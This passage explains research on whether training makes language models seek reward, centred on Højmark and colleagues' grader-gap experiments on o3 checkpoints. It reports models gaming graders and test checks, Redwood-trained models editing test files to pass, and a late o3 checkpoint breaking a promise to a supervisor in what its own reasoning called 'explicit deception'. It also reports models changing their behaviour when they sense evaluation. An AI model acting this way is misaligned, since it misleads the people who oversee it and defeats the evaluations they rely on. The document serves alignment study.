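Suppose developers want honest answers and the grader rewards honest answers. A model that tries to do what the developers want and a model that tries to please the grader will both answer honestly and get full marks.

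In CoinRun, designers could separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the wall by moving the coin, because an agent that ran to the wall then earned less. This remedy is much weaker against reward-seeking, because the designers must also decide what the grader will reward in each new case, and a model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward there too.

A model's written reasoning only partly shows whether it is seeking reward. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, the prompt didn't mention grading and the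 model never wrote about it. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt and checking whether the model follows it would be simpler, but capable models often recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another thought the stated preference was a trap. OpenAI notes more generally that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

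### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages as if an invented fact were true, and the model under study learns to predict their text. The researchers then observed the model's behaviour without rewarding it, as in the devaluation tests on rats.

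They began with three choices of programming style that have no right answer:

- building a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or in a loop
- putting text in single or double quotes
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

Teaching a model a single belief wasn't enough to show that it acts on the reward it expects. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be doing so because it inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted comprehensions.

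The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority in every experiment. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers feature f and the other authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

These invented figures show how to read it:

| What the model follows | Comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions if the preferences are reversed | Grader gap |
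|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The other authority was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to act on it. There were about 4,600 documents about each authority, and they described only what it wanted or required. They left out how AI systems behaved, because the model might otherwise have imitated that behaviour.

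To average over features, the researchers converted each rate to log-odds, log[rate/(1 − rate)], before subtracting. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, so log-odds give proper weight to changes near 0% and 100%.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They came from an o3 run that trained only for capabilities, without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then measured the copies' programming style in 14 coding tests.

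The grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rival authorities. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader gap was clear in short Python problems and a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain in two of the other tests.

The gaps between other authorities stayed flat, which helps to rule out some simpler explanations. If later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so remembered more of them, those gaps should have grown too. Højmark and colleagues also argue that even if documents about the grader are more convincing than the rest, this couldn't explain a change between checkpoints. That holds only if the advantage stays the same size as the model changes. In one transcript, a copy of the late checkpoint recalled the grader's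 preference for single quotes but not the leadership's preference for double quotes, so some of the growth could come from remembering graders more readily.

### Honesty that depended on the grader

The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its assignment without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

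| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one transcript, a copy of the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, but expected the unit tests to fail if it did, and decided to make the promise and then use the tool, which it called "explicit deception" in its reasoning.

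Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty made the model much more honest. The late checkpoint may have assumed all along that finishing earns reward, or the new belief that honesty is rewarded may have overridden a habit of finishing tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because both sets drew attention to honesty.

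In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to regulators. The late checkpoint's behaviour again depended much more on the grader's supposed preference than the early checkpoint's did.

Developers who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late checkpoint was honest. If training against dishonesty mainly teaches such a model that graders punish dishonesty, the model may be dishonest again wherever it believes no grader will notice. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern, but their experiments didn't include safety training, so they don't show how much such training would reduce the grader gap.

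### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In short Python problems, the measure correctly showed which authority each version had been trained to please. On comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But in the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned that way, and training had moved this version towards users. A change in the gap is therefore easier to interpret than its size in any one model.

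They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. Reward hacking of this kind doesn't have to involve reward-seeking, since a model could learn to tamper with difficult tests as a fixed habit, without considering who scores them. These are the average grader gaps for comprehensions in short Python problems, over the three rival authorities:

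| Model | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models had learned something more general than how to edit tests. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected it less. An OpenAI grader may also be less relevant to a model from another company.

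The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one model family. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported a failed replication on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result in a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the method working.

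### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward can strengthen a way of thinking only if the model sometimes uses it and it earns more than the alternatives. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a simple mathematical model. On each task, a language model either thinks about what the grader wants, with probability p, or relies on a habit specific to that task:

expected reward = p × (reward when thinking about the grader) + (1 − p) × (reward when using the habit)

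Training raises p if the first reward is higher. It also improves both skills, each in proportion to how often the model uses it. What the model learns on one task can carry over to others, and thinking about the grader may carry over more than the habits do.

We can work through a smaller version by hand. Suppose the model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time on any coding task. Each task also has its own habit, which succeeds 40% of the time at first. Every round of practice on a task halves its habit's failure rate, so the habit's success rate rises from 40% to 70% and then to 85%. The success rate of thinking about the grader stays at 60%, because the model rarely does it. After each round, the odds of thinking about the grader are multiplied by its success rate divided by the habit's.

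On a new task, this ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the second round on the same task it is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86, so thinking about the grader starts to lose ground. Now divide 12 rounds of training among different numbers of tasks:

| Training | Odds multiplied by | Final share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 12 rounds | 0.011 | 0.01% |
| 4 tasks, 3 rounds each | 0.68 | 0.7% |
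| 6 tasks, 2 rounds each | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 12 tasks, 1 round each | 130 | 57% |

With the same amount of training, the habit works better than thinking about the grader on one task, but worse on twelve. The habit has time to become the better method when the model trains on only one task. With twelve, the model keeps meeting tasks for which it has no good habit, while thinking about the grader works on all of them from the start.

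*Physics of RL* trains on all tasks in parallel until learning levels off, instead of for a fixed number of rounds, but reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more tasks it needs to become dominant. In the post's simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplied the required number of tasks by roughly the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It splits the change in how often a trait appears during training into the separate pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. The aim is to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

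More varied tasks favour reward-seeking in *Physics of RL*, whereas more varied levels in CoinRun made the wrong goal less likely. Variety removes unintended goals that fail on some tasks, such as running to the wall in CoinRun, which stopped earning reward once the coin moved. But it may strengthen the goal of doing what the grader rewards, because that goal earns reward in every task.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and readers of *Physics of RL* questioned some of them:

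- Thinking about the grader must help at first. If it also succeeded only 40% of the time in the example, the ratio on a new task would be 1, and twelve tasks would leave its share at 1%.
- It must carry over between tasks better than the alternatives do. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks, so varied training should favour ordinary general skills too.
- It must be worth its cost. The model ignores the effort of reasoning about a grader, and a penalty on long answers would count against it.
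- The model must treat the tasks as similar enough to share a strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training on a changing mixture of objectives can instead produce conditional policies, in which a system behaves differently in each environment it can recognise.

*Physics of RL* calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them in small language models where researchers can set the starting advantage and measure how skills carry over. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues didn't compare runs with more and less varied tasks.

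### Other explanations

A model could also follow a grader because it defers to authority. OpenAI trains its models to rank some instructions above others, and some early versions of the researchers' own test models kept returning to that ranking, for example by putting company policy above a user's request. General obedience doesn't explain the o3 results well, since the leadership and the law are also authorities and their influence hardly grew relative to each other. But the model may have learned to treat the grader specifically as the authority on coding tasks. Researchers could test this with documents about a retired grader whose scores no longer affect anything. A reward-seeking model would have no reason to follow that grader, while an obedient model might still follow it.

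The model may instead be playing a character. Its training data includes a great deal of text about AI systems that chase high scores, and it may be imitating them. One copy of the late o3 checkpoint reasoned that "as ChatGPT, we must produce code that would score well", which could reflect a role as much as a desire. To test this, researchers could change what the documents say about the assistant's character without changing the model's beliefs about the grader. If the grader gap disappeared, the character would be the more likely cause.

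However, character and reward-seeking may not be separate causes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motivations as high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas, and argues that exploration determines which motivations are tested against the reward. If so, reward could strengthen a score-chasing character once the model has tried it. Turner's argument about the button also applies here, since training can't strengthen a character that the model never adopts.

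The model might also want something that reward leads to. A high score makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and may lead developers to deploy that version. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that survive training equally well, that there is no reason to think it the most likely of them, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may help, in which training prompts explicitly permit an unwanted behaviour so that a model can earn the reward without going against its instructions.

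In ordinary training, these motives lead to the same choices. They come apart only if a model believes that score, training and deployment no longer go together, as in this invented choice:

| Option | Grader's score | What the developers will do with the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Discard it |
| B | 0.6 | Train the model to repeat it |
| C | 0.2 | Use it as their reason to deploy the model |

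A model that acts to get a high score should choose A, one that acts to be reinforced should choose B, and one that acts to be deployed should choose C. Højmark and colleagues' documents contrasted the grader with other authorities but didn't separate the grader's score from its consequences. Some models do seem to take those consequences into account. In October 2026, Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a study of another language model.

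A model's motive affects what it does when grading stops. A model that behaved well only to get deployed has no reason to continue once it is deployed, unless developers could still withdraw it. An obedient model would look for someone else to obey. A model that aims for a high score might stop trying or look for something that still gives scores. *Physics of RL* suggests another possibility in a reply to a reader: the model might do what a good grader would reward if there were one, and so behave perfectly well.
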